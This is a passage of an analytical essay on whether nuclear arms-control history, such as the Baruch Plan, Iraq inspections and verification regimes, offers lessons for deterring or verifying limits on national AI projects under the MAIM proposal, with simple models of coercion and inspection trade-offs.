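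Hendrycks and Khoja also explain how such threats could lead to an agreement. They claim that states will want to sabotage a rival that is close to superintelligence (AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks), whether or not anyone adopts MAIM. If states do this without warning and on poor intelligence, they may attack too early or by mistake. If they make clear which activities they would attack and how they would escalate, the rival has a reason to avoid those activities and to let others check that it has. Inspections could then gradually supplement spying and sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that wary states would accept a voluntary halt unless someone could detect and stop violations. They also doubt that states would build a verification system without a strong reason, which they expect deterrence to provide.

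The Iran case shows that a state will attack to keep a rival from gaining a capability, but it gives weaker support to the second part of this argument, that threats of sabotage lead to inspections. Inspectors lost access because of the 2025 strikes, and the 2015 agreement followed sanctions and an American concession on enrichment. Hendrycks and Khoja could fairly answer that nobody tried their full plan on Iran, and that they base their case on the features of AI rather than on history. Even so, their claim about inspections would still lack a clear historical example.

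*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) makes a more detailed case for applying the record to inspections. It examines treaties against the spread of nuclear weapons, treaties limiting the American and Soviet (later Russian) arsenals, and bans on nuclear tests. In each category, the strongest verification system in wide use has had no known major failure, but weaker systems have failed. For example, inspectors repeatedly missed secret sites when they concentrated on those that governments had declared. Governments strengthened the system considerably after Iraq came close to a bomb despite inspections.

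Baker went through the likely objections to AI inspections one at a time and looked for a nuclear precedent for each:

- **Secrecy.** Companies and governments would worry about exposing their data centers to spies and saboteurs. But nearly all states have disclosed where their nuclear energy facilities are, and the superpowers even told each other the locations of their nuclear weapon bases.
- **Cost.** Inspections cost money and interrupt work. By Baker's rough calculation, the direct cost would be similar to that of nuclear inspections or lower, provided the rules covered only very large computations in data centers.
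- **Precedent.** Governments have little legal authority or experience to build on. But the strongest nuclear systems all grew out of weaker ones, and the superpowers inspected each other's intermediate-range missiles before their long-range ones.

These answers depend on considerable preparation. Engineers would have to find affordable ways to check how a chip has been used without revealing the data and software on it. Governments would have to start a limited inspection system early so they could expand it quickly once they had the political will. Baker also thought in 2023 that states would accept less costly verification for AI than for nuclear weapons, because AI security was a lower priority.

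The perfect record of the strongest systems is weaker evidence than it sounds. Baker counts at most a few known attempts at serious violations. If there were three, a system that caught only 37% of violations would still have had about a 5% chance of catching them all. The count also excludes violations that nobody discovered. Uppsala University (2026) also reports that nearly 40% of arms control agreements have no oversight.

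Another difficulty is that Baker counts a problem as manageable if governments adopted a nuclear verification system that worked despite a problem at least as hard. Secrecy can therefore count as manageable because of one treaty and cost because of another, but an AI treaty would have to solve both at once. Still, if Baker's argument is right, a rival could accept limits that others can check even if no one had threatened it.

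### The case that the technologies differ too much

In *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), Lauren Kahn and Michael Horowitz, who study military technology, describe the nuclear nonproliferation regime as essentially an export cartel whose members supply nuclear material to countries that want energy and deny it to those that want bombs. Such a cartel works only if outsiders can't get the material elsewhere. Plutonium and enriched uranium meet that condition, but Kahn and Horowitz think nothing used in AI does.

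Advanced chips come closest, since a few companies dominate their design and manufacture. But smugglers have reportedly moved large numbers of them into China, Chinese companies may eventually make their own, and better algorithms can partly compensate for weaker chips. Export controls also give the target a reason to develop substitutes. Kahn and Horowitz conclude that such controls gain time for the country that imposes them but can't stop the technology from spreading.

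They also think AI differs in what a government gains by acquiring it. In their view, a country either has the bomb or doesn't, because even a crude first weapon changes its position in the world. AI is more like electricity or the combustion engine, because its value depends on how well it performs. If that's right, a coercer will find it hard to specify what the rival must not do, since no single step in AI matters as much as a first bomb.

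Afina and Lewis (2023), in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, emphasize physical evidence. A bomb program needs special materials such as plutonium and highly enriched uranium, and inspectors can detect tiny traces of them. Software leaves no such traces, and a model is hard to contain once a company publishes it. Afina and Lewis add that a deep fear of nuclear war motivated the nuclear treaties, while there was no hard scientific evidence that AI posed a catastrophic risk. That claim about AI risk, made in June 2023, is the part of their case most likely to be out of date, but the argument about physical traces doesn't depend on it.

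This position still has supporters. In a July 2026 paper, the National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American defense think tank, called it a "category error" to treat AI as a class of weapons that governments can count and cap. It argued that the rivalry is an industrial competition over computing power, chip factories, talent and energy, and that arms control was never designed for such a competition.

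Many who reject the nuclear comparison still draw lessons from other agreements. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, accept that bombs and advanced AI both depend on scarce physical inputs, but they think the differences matter more. They prefer agreements that limit behavior rather than technology. The Incidents at Sea Agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union, for example, restricts how warships maneuver near each other, so it doesn't become obsolete when the ships improve. Similarly, in 2015 Presidents Obama and Xi pledged not to steal intellectual property by hacking, although neither could stop the other from keeping the ability to hack.

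American officials had been openly preparing sanctions against Chinese companies in the weeks before the hacking pledge. Pressure may therefore have helped produce a promise about a technology that is cheap, widespread and mostly civilian. But the pledge covered conduct and provided for no inspectors, and people still dispute how well China kept it.

Kahn and Horowitz make a strong case against copying the nonproliferation regime, but it doesn't fully apply to threats. Such a regime has to keep a technology from dozens of countries, whereas a state making threats may need to change the mind of only one government. Kahn and Horowitz also concede that superintelligence, which they call an ambiguous and unproven concept, might give its creator a lasting advantage. Hendrycks and Khoja want to deter that kind of AI, so both pairs could be right about different systems.

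### What the nuclear analogy is used for

Hatz asked what researchers actually do with the nuclear comparison. To find out, Hatz searched academic databases, preprints and the web for English-language work that draws on nuclear history to give advice about AI, then followed up the reference lists. A work had to engage properly with a nuclear case or theory and make recommendations about AI. The 43 works that qualified deal with four problem areas:

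- **The early years of a powerful technology.** Several of these studies go back to the period before the first atomic bomb, when the physicist Leo Szilard tried to keep research on fission secret.
- **International security and strategy.** This work adapts ideas such as deterrence, arms races and control over scarce inputs.
- **International institutions and agreements.** Much of it asks whether AI needs its own version of the International Atomic Energy Agency, and most of the analyses stress the limits of that model.
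- **Domestic safety regulation.** Researchers borrow from the regulation of nuclear power plants, and they are fairly optimistic about it.

The 43 include examples of all three uses that Hatz defends: concepts, warnings and precedents for radical proposals. MAIM adapts a nuclear concept to AI. Toby Ord studied Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project and warned that AI developers shouldn't put off safety work in the hope that secrecy will give them time for it later. Emery-Xu and colleagues revived a 1946 plan for international control of atomic energy as a precedent for AI.

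The review can't show how often the analogy leads people to the right answer. Hatz describes how researchers use the analogy, and deliberately included only work that engaged with a nuclear case and made recommendations. Someone who looked at the comparison, found it useless and stopped there would probably not be among the 43.

A concept can also apply to AI and still support opposing policies. Hatz describes two works that apply nuclear deterrence directly to AI infrastructure, such as data centers. Hendrycks and colleagues want the infrastructure to stay vulnerable so that rivals can threaten it, while Seth Baum and colleagues suggest protecting it by threatening retaliation against anyone who attacks it.

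### The Baruch Plan

Many of the warnings come from one failed negotiation. In March 1946 an American committee proposed that a United Nations authority own the raw materials for atomic weapons and run every dangerous nuclear facility. The United States would hand over its bombs in stages. Bernard Baruch, the financier whom President Truman chose to present the proposal, added a threat of "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violators, possibly including atomic attack. His version would also have removed the Security Council veto on atomic matters and begun with a survey of Soviet resources, before the United States had given up much. The Soviet Union replied with a proposal to destroy all atomic weapons within three months, which was equally unacceptable to the Americans. The negotiations had failed by the end of the year, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

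Boudreaux and colleagues, among the researchers Hatz reviewed, conclude that rivals won't see a plan as fair if it locks in one country's lead. This is plausible, but the failure of the Baruch Plan is poor evidence for it, because a fairer plan would probably have failed too. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, judge that the failure had several causes, any of which might have been enough. Stalin was committed to building a bomb and opposed foreign inspectors. Many American officials didn't want to give up their own bombs, and the two countries were already in dispute over Europe and Iran.

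Zaidi and Dafoe treat the whole episode as effectively one observation, because a single large shock could have changed how it ended. They therefore recommend paying less attention to the outcome and more to how the people involved formed beliefs and reacted to each other. Henry Wallace, a member of Truman's cabinet, noticed the problem with the first stage at the time. He pointed out that the Soviet Union's only two cards were American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium and thorium, and that the plan asked it to show both immediately.

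Studied this way, the episode also contains some evidence about coercion. Many American policymakers believed that their monopoly on the bomb gave them diplomatic leverage. Secretary of State James Byrnes accepted a more cooperative approach after he realized that the bomb wasn't helping him in negotiations with the Soviets. The Soviet Union had reason to fear that inspectors might reveal targets for a preventive attack. Several American generals argued for using force before the Soviet Union got the bomb, and in 1949 the military analyst George Eliot proposed giving Moscow an ultimatum to accept the Baruch Plan or have its atomic facilities bombed.

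A threat can make the target less willing to accept the inspections that the coercer wants. Hendrycks and Khoja's proposal would face the same difficulty, since inspectors would be visiting data centers that the inspectors' own government was threatening to sabotage. The nuclear history helps identify this problem, but we can't use it to estimate how large the effect would be for AI. It might be smaller, because a large data center is much easier to find than a Soviet uranium plant was in the 1940s.

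### Borrowing the method

*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) begins with a later negotiation, over a ban on all nuclear tests. In early 1963 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year, and the United States wanted seven. Inspections mattered because seismographs couldn't always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, but they also created opportunities for spying. Daley stresses that each number reflected how much uncertainty a government would accept, not a technical calculation. The treaty the two governments signed that year didn't cover underground tests, the kind that required intrusive inspection.

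Daley applies the same reasoning to an imagined agreement in which the United States and China must declare in advance any AI training run above a set amount of computation. A jointly governed office would compare records from the chips with chip inventories and ask for access if something looked wrong. Daley mainly argues that solving one problem in such a system can worsen another. Giving inspectors more access makes cheating harder to hide but exposes valuable secrets, while limiting their access leaves doubt that domestic opponents of the agreement can use to demand more. Better AI analysis helps inspectors catch violations, but it also lets them infer more about legitimate work. If Daley is right, Baker's method of taking the obstacles one at a time makes the task look easier than it is.

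Daley calls the analogy "methodological, not strategic". Nuclear history helps us work out what an inspector must see and what else the inspector will learn, but it gives much less reason to expect that AI rivals will want an agreement. Some nuclear agreements rested partly on both sides accepting that they were roughly equal and could destroy each other. A country that expects its lead in AI to become a permanent monopoly has no comparable reason to accept limits. Daley therefore assumes that each country wants warning of what the other is doing, and writes that verification "cannot manufacture a mutual interest in restraint where none exists."

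Hendrycks and Khoja would say that threats can create the interest that Daley has to assume. A leader who expects rivals to wreck a project before it succeeds has less reason to race and more reason to negotiate. Daley's method doesn't answer the behavioral question of whether governments would respond this way.

### When a difference is a lesson

Hatz argues that differences between the technologies can be informative in themselves. If a policy worked for nuclear weapons but won't work for AI, that is worth knowing. But to conclude that the policy will fail for AI, we have to know that it worked for nuclear weapons because of some feature AI lacks. That is a causal claim about nuclear history, and with only one technology in the record, it's just as hard to establish as the claim that a policy will carry over.

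To explain why so few countries built nuclear weapons, Kahn and Horowitz emphasize control over scarce materials, while Miller's evidence suggests that dependence on the United States also mattered. These explanations have different implications for an American ally that wants to pursue an AI project against American wishes. If control over materials stopped the spread of the bomb, American pressure may well fail, because the ally can eventually get chips elsewhere. If dependence did, the pressure may succeed, because the ally still needs American protection. Chips are easier to replace than enriched uranium, but that difference is decisive only if the explanation based on materials is right. Under either explanation, American pressure on China should be weak.

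We can safely reason from some differences between nuclear technology and AI without this history. For example, we know from physics that an instrument that detects traces of uranium won't detect a training run. But that rules out only one kind of instrument. Daley points out that data centers and their power sources are visible and could be made to produce records of how operators have used them.

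It is much harder to infer from a difference in technology how a government will respond to a threat. The middle position is right to be wary of nuclear success rates, but using it to predict whether coercion will help or hurt requires the same causal knowledge that the other two positions lack. Without that knowledge, it gives a government a list of ways a threat might lead toward or away from an agreement.

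### Where the views part

These writers would agree about much more if they could settle a handful of factual questions:

- **Does a lead in AI last?** Hendrycks and Khoja expect that AI systems which do AI research without human help could turn a lead into dominance. Kahn and Horowitz think the strategic value of AI rises gradually, at least short of superintelligence.
- **Does a threatened rival open up or hide?** Hendrycks and Khoja expect threats to push states toward transparency. The Soviet fear of inspections in the 1940s points the other way.
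- **Do civilian use and private ownership change how governments respond to pressure?** Klyman and Piliero consider them important reasons why AI is harder to control. Baker notes that nuclear inspectors also had to deal with companies and dual-use materials.
- **Can anyone control or count the chips?** Kahn and Horowitz doubt that controls can hold for long. Baker thinks inspectors could keep track of the most advanced chips if engineers and governments prepare for it.
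- **Is AI changing too fast for threats and treaties?** Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026), in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age*, warn that AI laboratories can alter global security faster than governments can design rules. Hendrycks and Khoja think that even an AI system improving itself would take months or years to reach superintelligence, which would leave rivals time to act.
- **Have great powers ever agreed to something comparable?** According to *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, history offers no clear case of great powers holding back a potent military technology when they had nothing ready to replace it. The superpower treaties in Baker's study mostly limited weapons that both sides already had in large numbers.

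## Whether a sabotage threat works like a nuclear threat

Most threats in the nuclear record were to punish a government for something it had done or refused to do. Under MAIM, a state would threaten to sabotage the forbidden project itself. In terms of external validity, that is a different treatment, and its effects could differ from those of nuclear threats and sanctions even if AI resembled nuclear technology in every other respect.

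### Three kinds of threat

A state that launches a nuclear attack may well destroy its target, but it expects to lose its own cities afterward. That loss is so much larger than any gain from attacking that the threat of retaliation doesn't have to be very believable to deter it. Leaders take even a small chance of catastrophe seriously, as Karl Mueller points out in his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025).

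Punishment for refusing a demand is usually much milder. A government that keeps its centrifuges running under sanctions loses trade but still has the centrifuges, and it may decide they are worth the lost trade. Most of the sanctions data concern threats of this kind.

When a state threatens to disable a project, the target stands to lose only the project, and only if the sabotage works. Strategists call this denial. The nuclear examples, including Osirak and Stuxnet, were surprise attacks. They can show how long an attack delayed a program, but not whether a threat would have persuaded the government to stop.

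### Why stop if the worst outcome is being stopped?

In *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), Iskander Rehman, Mueller and Michael Mazarr of the RAND Corporation, an American research organization, objected that halting would entail "essentially the same costs as being the victim of a MAIM attack" (quoted by Hendrycks and Khoja). A state loses its program whether it halts or is successfully attacked, so the threat gives a state that might withstand an attack no reason to halt.

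A little algebra shows how far the objection goes. Count the loss of the project as zero. Let V be the value of finishing it, p the chance that sabotage succeeds, K any extra punishment that comes with successful sabotage, and B what the state gains by stopping. Going ahead is then worth (1 − p)V − pK on average, and stopping is worth B. The state stops only if

$$B + pK > (1-p)V$$

Suppose that V is 100 and p is 0.7. The state stops only if B + 0.7K is more than 30. If B and K are both zero, the state gets nothing by stopping and has a 30% chance of winning 100 by continuing, so it continues. It would also continue if sabotage worked 99% of the time. If sabotage were certain to work, the state would be indifferent between stopping and continuing.

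The next table shows how much B or K would have to exceed, if the other were zero, for the state to stop.

| Chance that sabotage succeeds | Benefit of stopping (B) | Extra punishment (K) |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 70 | 233 |
| 50% | 50 | 100 |
| 70% | 30 | 43 |
| 90% | 10 | 11 |

*Refining MAIM* lists the same requirement, that the threat must outweigh what the target could gain, among seven conditions for deterrence. Others are that the deterring state can monitor the red line and that its capability and will are credible.

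The objection is strongest when stopping brings no benefit, which is rarely true. Frontier AI projects cost billions of dollars, and a state that never starts one saves that money. Suppose the whole project costs 35 on the same scale. Before the state spends anything, B is 35, which is more than 30, so the threat deters. Once the state has spent 25, stopping saves only 10, and the same threat fails. This is one reason to expect MAIM to work better at deterring new projects than at compelling states to stop projects already under way.

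Sabotage can be a stronger threat than sanctions and a weaker one than nuclear retaliation. A state that suffers sanctions but keeps its project still gets the full V of 100, so it stops only if B plus the expected punishment exceeds 100. Sanctions that caused a loss of 20 would fall far short even if they were certain. Sabotage with a 70% chance of success reduces the project's expected value by 70. If nuclear retaliation would cause a loss of 10,000, anything above a 1% chance of it is enough to make the state stop. The success rates of sanctions and nuclear threats could therefore overstate or understate how often sabotage threats would work, depending on p, V and B, which nobody has measured for AI.

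### Reliability and attribution

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, Wildeford and Delaney list seven features of mutual assured destruction that MAIM lacks or may lack. For example, a nuclear launch is unmistakable, while AI improves by small steps, and a rival may not know which step to respond to. They also argue that a country usually knows who fired a missile at it, but AI-run attacks could imitate another country's methods. And while nuclear retaliation is almost sure to get through, a sabotaged developer could rebuild its data centers or move the training elsewhere.

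Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this objection judges MAIM by the standards of retaliation. A state that sabotages a dangerous project isn't responding to an attack, so it has no attacker to identify. The developer loses the project whether or not it can identify the saboteur.

They are right about attribution, at least when the aim is to stop the project. Poor attribution may even help the saboteur because, as Mueller notes, retaliatory threats do little to deter an attacker who expects to stay hidden. But it hinders a saboteur who wants an agreement, because a government that doesn't know who damaged its training run doesn't know whom to negotiate with or whose promise to stop would be worth having.

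The reply is less convincing on reliability. When K is zero, the threat depends entirely on p, the chance that sabotage succeeds. Nuclear deterrence can work despite considerable doubt about whether retaliation will come, because the punishment is enormous, but nothing makes up for a low p in a pure threat of sabotage. MAIM therefore needs reliability more than nuclear deterrence does, even though the means of sabotage are much less tested than nuclear missiles.

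Hendrycks and Khoja also answer the RAND objection. They think MAIM can be useful even if it doesn't stop a rival from pursuing superintelligence, because states can aim their threats at especially risky methods. Their main example is "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research and development without human involvement. A rival that expects sabotage if it tries this may choose a slower and safer method.

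This is a good answer, because a state that changes its method doesn't lose everything. Suppose the risky method is worth 100 and a slower one that the rival won't sabotage is worth 50. With p at 0.7, the risky method is worth 30 on average, so the state switches even though K is zero and the threat is far from certain.

Steering fails if the state expects its rival to sabotage the slower project too. With the same 70% chance of sabotage, that project is worth only 15, and the state may as well take the risky route. For steering to work, the rival has to tolerate some progress, and the state has to believe that the rival will.

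A threatened state can also protect its project. If better defenses cut the chance of successful sabotage from 70% to 40%, the expected value of the risky method rises from 30 to 60, so the state would pay up to 30 for those defenses. Hendrycks and Khoja count that expense as a benefit of MAIM because it leaves less for research, and they think a rival that decided to harden its project would also reveal its intentions. But the defenses would make the project harder to sabotage and probably harder to inspect.

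### The promise that has to come with the threat

Pauly uses the case of Iraq in the 1990s to show why a threat can be severe and fully believable and still fail. Pauly quotes Saddam Hussein telling his advisers that Iraq could have "sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without inspectors." By then Iraq had destroyed its weapons programs and let inspectors in, though it hadn't disclosed everything. Its leaders had concluded that no amount of compliance would get the sanctions lifted.

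Let r be the chance that the extra punishment comes even if the state stops. The condition for stopping then becomes

$$B + (p-r)K > (1-p)V$$

With V at 100, p at 0.7 and B at zero, a punishment K of 50 is enough if the state is sure that complying will prevent it, since 0.7 × 50 is 35. If the state expects a 20% chance of punishment even if it complies, the figure falls to (0.7 − 0.2) × 50, or 25, and the threat fails. If the state thinks punishment is equally likely either way, as Saddam did, the size of K makes no difference.

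Pauly gives three reasons why targets expect to suffer after complying. Coercers often make several demands at once, so giving way on one brings no relief. There may be more than one coercer, and a deal with one doesn't bind the others. A concession can also reveal information that invites new threats. He also describes how negotiators have dealt with these problems. The Obama administration separated its nuclear demands on Iran from those about missiles and foreign policy. Before the 2003 deal, Britain and the United States showed Libya some of their intelligence on its nuclear suppliers, so that Qaddafi knew a confession would tell them little new.

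All three problems could arise with AI. Washington and Beijing have many other disputes, and either could be tempted to use the same threat in several of those disputes. Russia might sabotage an American project even if China was satisfied with it. A government that declares its data centers to inspectors may also be giving its rivals a list of targets.

A threat to disable a project may still need to come with assurance, even though nobody can sabotage a project that no longer exists. A state that stops may fear most that its rival will go on to build superintelligence. If so, stopping could be worse than losing the project to sabotage, and B would be negative.

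Suppose that a mutual halt is worth 50 to a state if its rival also halts, and −50 if the rival cheats and wins. If the state thinks there is an 85% chance that the rival will keep its word, then B is 0.85 × 50 − 0.15 × 50, or 35. That is more than 30, so the state stops. Now suppose the rival adds an extra punishment of 20 to make its threat more impressive, which contributes 0.7 × 20, or 14. If the threat also makes the rival look more aggressive and cuts trust to 65%, B falls to 15. The total is then 29, which is less than 30, so the state goes ahead. In this example, the harsher threat prevents the agreement it was supposed to produce. It does so whenever it lowers trust by more than about 19 percentage points, because each point of trust adds one unit to B.

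Those numbers are invented, but an experiment supports the idea that power can make a country's promises less credible. In *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro surveyed 1,028 Americans in March 2018 about an imaginary crisis in 2025. China demanded that the United States recognize its sovereignty over islands administered by Japan, and promised peaceful relations if it did. The researchers randomly varied which country had military superiority in the region, and whether China had kept an earlier island deal with Vietnam or pressed for more.

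When China was stronger, respondents found its threats more believable and its assurances less so. They found the assurances more believable when China had kept the Vietnamese deal. Respondents were more willing to accept the demand when they believed both the threat and the assurance. They were ordinary Americans reading about a territorial dispute, not leaders deciding whether to halt an AI project, so the size of these effects wouldn't carry over to AI, but the direction might, since the reasoning doesn't depend on what the dispute is about.

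The problem is unusually hard for AI because the technology itself could free a state from its promises. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, finds it hard to imagine anything the United States could say or do beforehand that would bind it once it was dominant. He considers building the promise into the AI. The developer's rules would forbid its models to help overthrow foreign governments and require them to block any attempt to build a model without that safeguard. He expects the United States might be unwilling to accept such a strict limit. China would also need a way to check that the rules were really in place.

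### A target that can hit back

Iraq had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with when Israel bombed Osirak, but the United States and China both have them, which gives each a reason to hesitate before sabotaging the other. The chance of successful sabotage, p, is the chance that the rival tries it multiplied by the chance that it works. If sabotage would work nine times in ten but the target thinks there is only a 50% chance that its rival would try, p is 0.45. With V at 100, the threshold for stopping rises from 10 to 55.

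Wildeford and Delaney consider this the biggest problem with MAIM. They point out that in 2018 the United States declared it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China's leaders might rather risk American dominance than nuclear war.

Hendrycks and Khoja cite similar American warnings to argue that vague red lines can still deter. They point out that no rival has taken down the American power grid, although nobody knows exactly which cyberattack would bring a nuclear response. But that example involves a threat of retaliation, where K is enormous, and the attack it deters is much like the ones MAIM relies on. If the example shows that vague threats work, it also suggests that a nuclear power can use one to protect its data centers.

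A saboteur can partly avoid the risk of nuclear retaliation by keeping its attacks small. Mueller expects attacks below some threshold to carry little risk of a nuclear response, though neither side would know exactly where the threshold lies. He adds that attacks subtle enough to hide may also do less damage. The covert tampering that a saboteur would dare to do may therefore not stop the project, and it may not dare to launch the missile strikes that might.

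In another chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, the political scientist James Fearon questions how much would be at stake. He argues that even a state with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at a wide range of tasks, could not safely disarm or conquer a well-prepared nuclear power. A target could respond to coercive threats on important matters by raising the risk of nuclear war. If Fearon is right, V is smaller than MAIM's supporters think, which makes a project easier to give up. But the rival also has less reason to risk a war over the project, so p falls too, and it isn't obvious which effect would be larger.

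Delaney gives rough odds for a case in which the United States leads and China considers sabotage. He estimates a 70% chance that China would expect near-total disempowerment if the United States built superintelligence alone, a 60% chance that China would then take effective action, and a 60% chance that the United States would then back down. Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance of a slowdown of six months or more. Raising each estimate by 10 percentage points gives 39%, and lowering each by 10 gives 15%. A slowdown would not itself be an agreement, though Delaney thinks both countries would then have an interest in developing ways to verify one.

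Mazarr would give up the threat altogether. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, he argues that MAIM reverses the logic of nuclear deterrence. The Cold War superpowers avoided war with each other because neither could strike first without facing retaliation, while MAIM requires both rivals to be always ready to strike first. He also worries that a state with superintelligence could block an attack, which would give its rival a reason to strike early. He proposes that the United States and China pledge not to attack each other's AI projects, and that the United States disperse and protect its own.

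In the inequality, the pledges would raise trust and the protection would lower p. That may well reduce the risk of war, but it also removes the pressure that Hendrycks and Khoja count on to get a reluctant rival to negotiate. Any limits would have to come from common interests, such as keeping biological weapons away from terrorists. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) set out a related RAND strategy that also relies on resilience and explicitly doesn't try to slow AI down.

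American strategists are still considering coercion. In August 2026, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published *Superpowers and AGI*, Jacob Stokes's study of the rivalry. The study recommends a practice exercise on when and how Washington might step in to keep China from reaching AGI. It also recommends that the government prepare to steal or reverse engineer the technology if China gets it first. None of its nine recommendations mentions strikes on data centers, but Stokes went further at an online event. Stokes said that the United States should prepare for scenarios that might call for extreme measures, including military strikes on Chinese data centers, and that government agencies should begin working out what intelligence would justify them.

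Preparing for a strike is not yet threatening one, which would also require a demand and an assurance. The study also recommends diplomatic channels with China on AI, and notes that American and Chinese leaders agreed in May 2026 to set one up. If the exercise goes ahead, it would be worth having someone play the Chinese government and decide whether to stop. That player would want to know what China would get in return and whether the United States would stop too.

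## Civilian use and private ownership of AI

A state that halts an AI project under threat will want proof that its rival has halted too. Much of that proof would have to come from company-owned data centers that also serve banks, hospitals and ordinary customers. Political scientists have studied in some depth how civilian use affects arms agreements, but they have mostly examined what inspectors can see rather than what threats achieve. Private ownership has been studied less, and some of the best examples come from industries that had little to lose from an agreement.

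### What inspectors learn by accident

The world spent about $2.7 trillion on its militaries in 2016, or 2.2% of its output. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) find this puzzling, because rivals could often settle their disputes on the same terms more cheaply by agreeing not to arm. Rivals may fail to agree because each fears the other will cheat in secret, but a state can remove that fear by letting in enough inspectors to detect any cheating almost at once. Coe and Vaynman therefore ask why states so often refuse inspections.

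Their answer is that inspectors also see things they didn't come to see. Someone who checks that a military base holds no banned missiles also learns how to attack the base. An agreement therefore has to be transparent enough that cheating doesn't pay. It also has to be secure enough that the inspecting government wouldn't rather attack, or build up its own forces, using what its inspectors have learned. If τ is the chance that inspectors detect cheating, transparency sets a minimum for τ and security sets a maximum. An agreement with inspections is possible only if

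$$\tau_{\min} \le \tau_{\max}$$

When spies and satellites alone reveal the minimum needed, the two states do not need inspectors. Coe and Vaynman show that if inspections gave away nothing of military value, an agreement would always be possible, even with a rival that could arm very quickly. The other side would notice cheating as quickly as it would notice open arming, so it would lose nothing by signing.

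In the model, strikes, sanctions, covert action and a counter-buildup are all costly ways to respond to a rival's arming. Coe and Vaynman don't study threats separately, but their reasoning implies that a threat has two opposite effects. In a simplified version with invented numbers, a state gains 60 if it cheats unnoticed and loses 40 if inspectors catch it, so it complies when the chance of detection, τ, is at least 60%. The inspecting government values the agreement at 35 and could gain 50 × τ by attacking with the information it has collected, so it keeps the agreement as long as τ is no more than 70%. The agreement therefore holds when τ is between 60% and 70%.

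Now suppose the inspecting government prepares to sabotage its rival's facilities. The rival's loss from getting caught cheating rises from 40 to 90, so a 40% chance of detection is enough to deter it. But the inspecting government can also make more use of what it learns from inspections, such as a facility's floor plan. If its gain from attacking doubles to 100 × τ, the rival can't safely allow a detection chance above 35%. That is below the 40% needed to deter cheating, so no agreement is possible. If the gain rises only to 70 × τ, the rival can safely allow a detection chance of up to 50%, and an agreement can survive. The effect of the sabotage threat therefore depends on how much inspections would help the attacker.

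Coe and Vaynman test their theory on Iraq between 1990 and 2003, the great powers between the world wars, and the superpowers during the Cold War. Together, these cases account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries.

In Iraq, the office that concealed weapons programs also guarded Saddam Hussein. The United States was trying to have him overthrown, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. Iraq had suspended its weapons programs by 1996 but kept obstructing visits to that office and to Saddam's palaces. It may have been protecting Saddam, or, as Pauly argues, it may have believed that compliance would never end the sanctions. Under either explanation, the United States had made inspections harder for Iraq to accept.

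Between the wars, the great powers limited large warships without inspections, because battleships take years to build and are hard to hide from spies. They reached no such agreement on aircraft or armies. Factories that made civilian planes could switch to making bombers, so checking a limit on aircraft would have required inspections inside the factories. Britain refused inspections, partly because they could have revealed that its military stocks had run dangerously low. France would then have learned that Britain's promise to help it against Germany was worth very little.

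The superpowers faced the same difficulty when they negotiated over intermediate-range missiles in the 1980s. The United States first proposed inspections at any time and place, then realized that it couldn't accept them on its own territory. The negotiators later devised a sensor for a Soviet missile plant that could show whether a departing missile was banned without revealing the design of the permitted ones. Both governments accepted the narrower inspections and signed the treaty in 1987.

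Much of this evidence consists of officials' statements, and an official who dislikes an agreement can always object that inspectors might be spies. Coe and Vaynman, in the appendix to *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, report that the United States sometimes proposed inspections it would have considered unsafe for itself, confident that the Soviet Union would refuse. In 1984, American agencies argued over whether to do this in the chemical weapons talks. A refusal to admit inspectors may therefore show only that a government didn't want the agreement. The Iraqi case is less open to this doubt because captured tapes record Saddam's officials privately discussing the danger from inspections.

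### Twenty-four technologies

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) examines how civilian use changes this trade-off. It separates two features of a technology that people usually treat as one. The first, distinguishability, is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses of the technology. It depends on what the technology looks like, how developers make it, how armed forces deploy it, and how fast someone could convert a civilian version to military use. When distinguishability is low, inspectors have to look more closely.

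Integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use a technology, and cheap technologies tend to be used more widely. When integration is high, each close inspection reveals more sensitive information. A visit to a drone factory, for example, could expose weaknesses in many other drones and trade secrets about their motors.

Vaynman and Volpe scored 24 weapons technologies, from firearms to cyber weapons, on both features and examined the attempts to limit them. They counted some technologies more than once because those technologies changed over time, which gives 29 episodes.

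| Military and civilian versions | Use | Episodes | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | Narrow | 2 | Agreements on long-range rockets after 1970 and on space technology before 1970 |
| Hard to tell apart | Narrow | 6 | Agreements on nuclear, chemical and early biological weapons; none on early rockets, early firearms or hypersonic vehicles |
| Easy to tell apart | Wide | 16 | Agreements in many cases, such as warships, aircraft and tanks, with restricted inspections or none |
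| Hard to tell apart | Wide | 5 | No agreements on cyber weapons, recent drones, motor vehicles or space technology after 1970; a ban on biological weapons without effective verification |

Nuclear technology is in the second row. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, so inspectors have to go inside. But an enrichment plant reveals little about a country's tanks, aircraft or wider economy. In 1967 West German officials worried that the Soviet Union would use international inspectors to steal nuclear trade secrets, but they didn't mention any danger to their conventional forces. They also recognized that Moscow would have less reason to attack if inspections showed they weren't building a bomb. Hendrycks and Khoja hope that fear of attack will lead AI developers to accept inspections too. In West Germany this could work partly because inspections posed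 so little risk to security.

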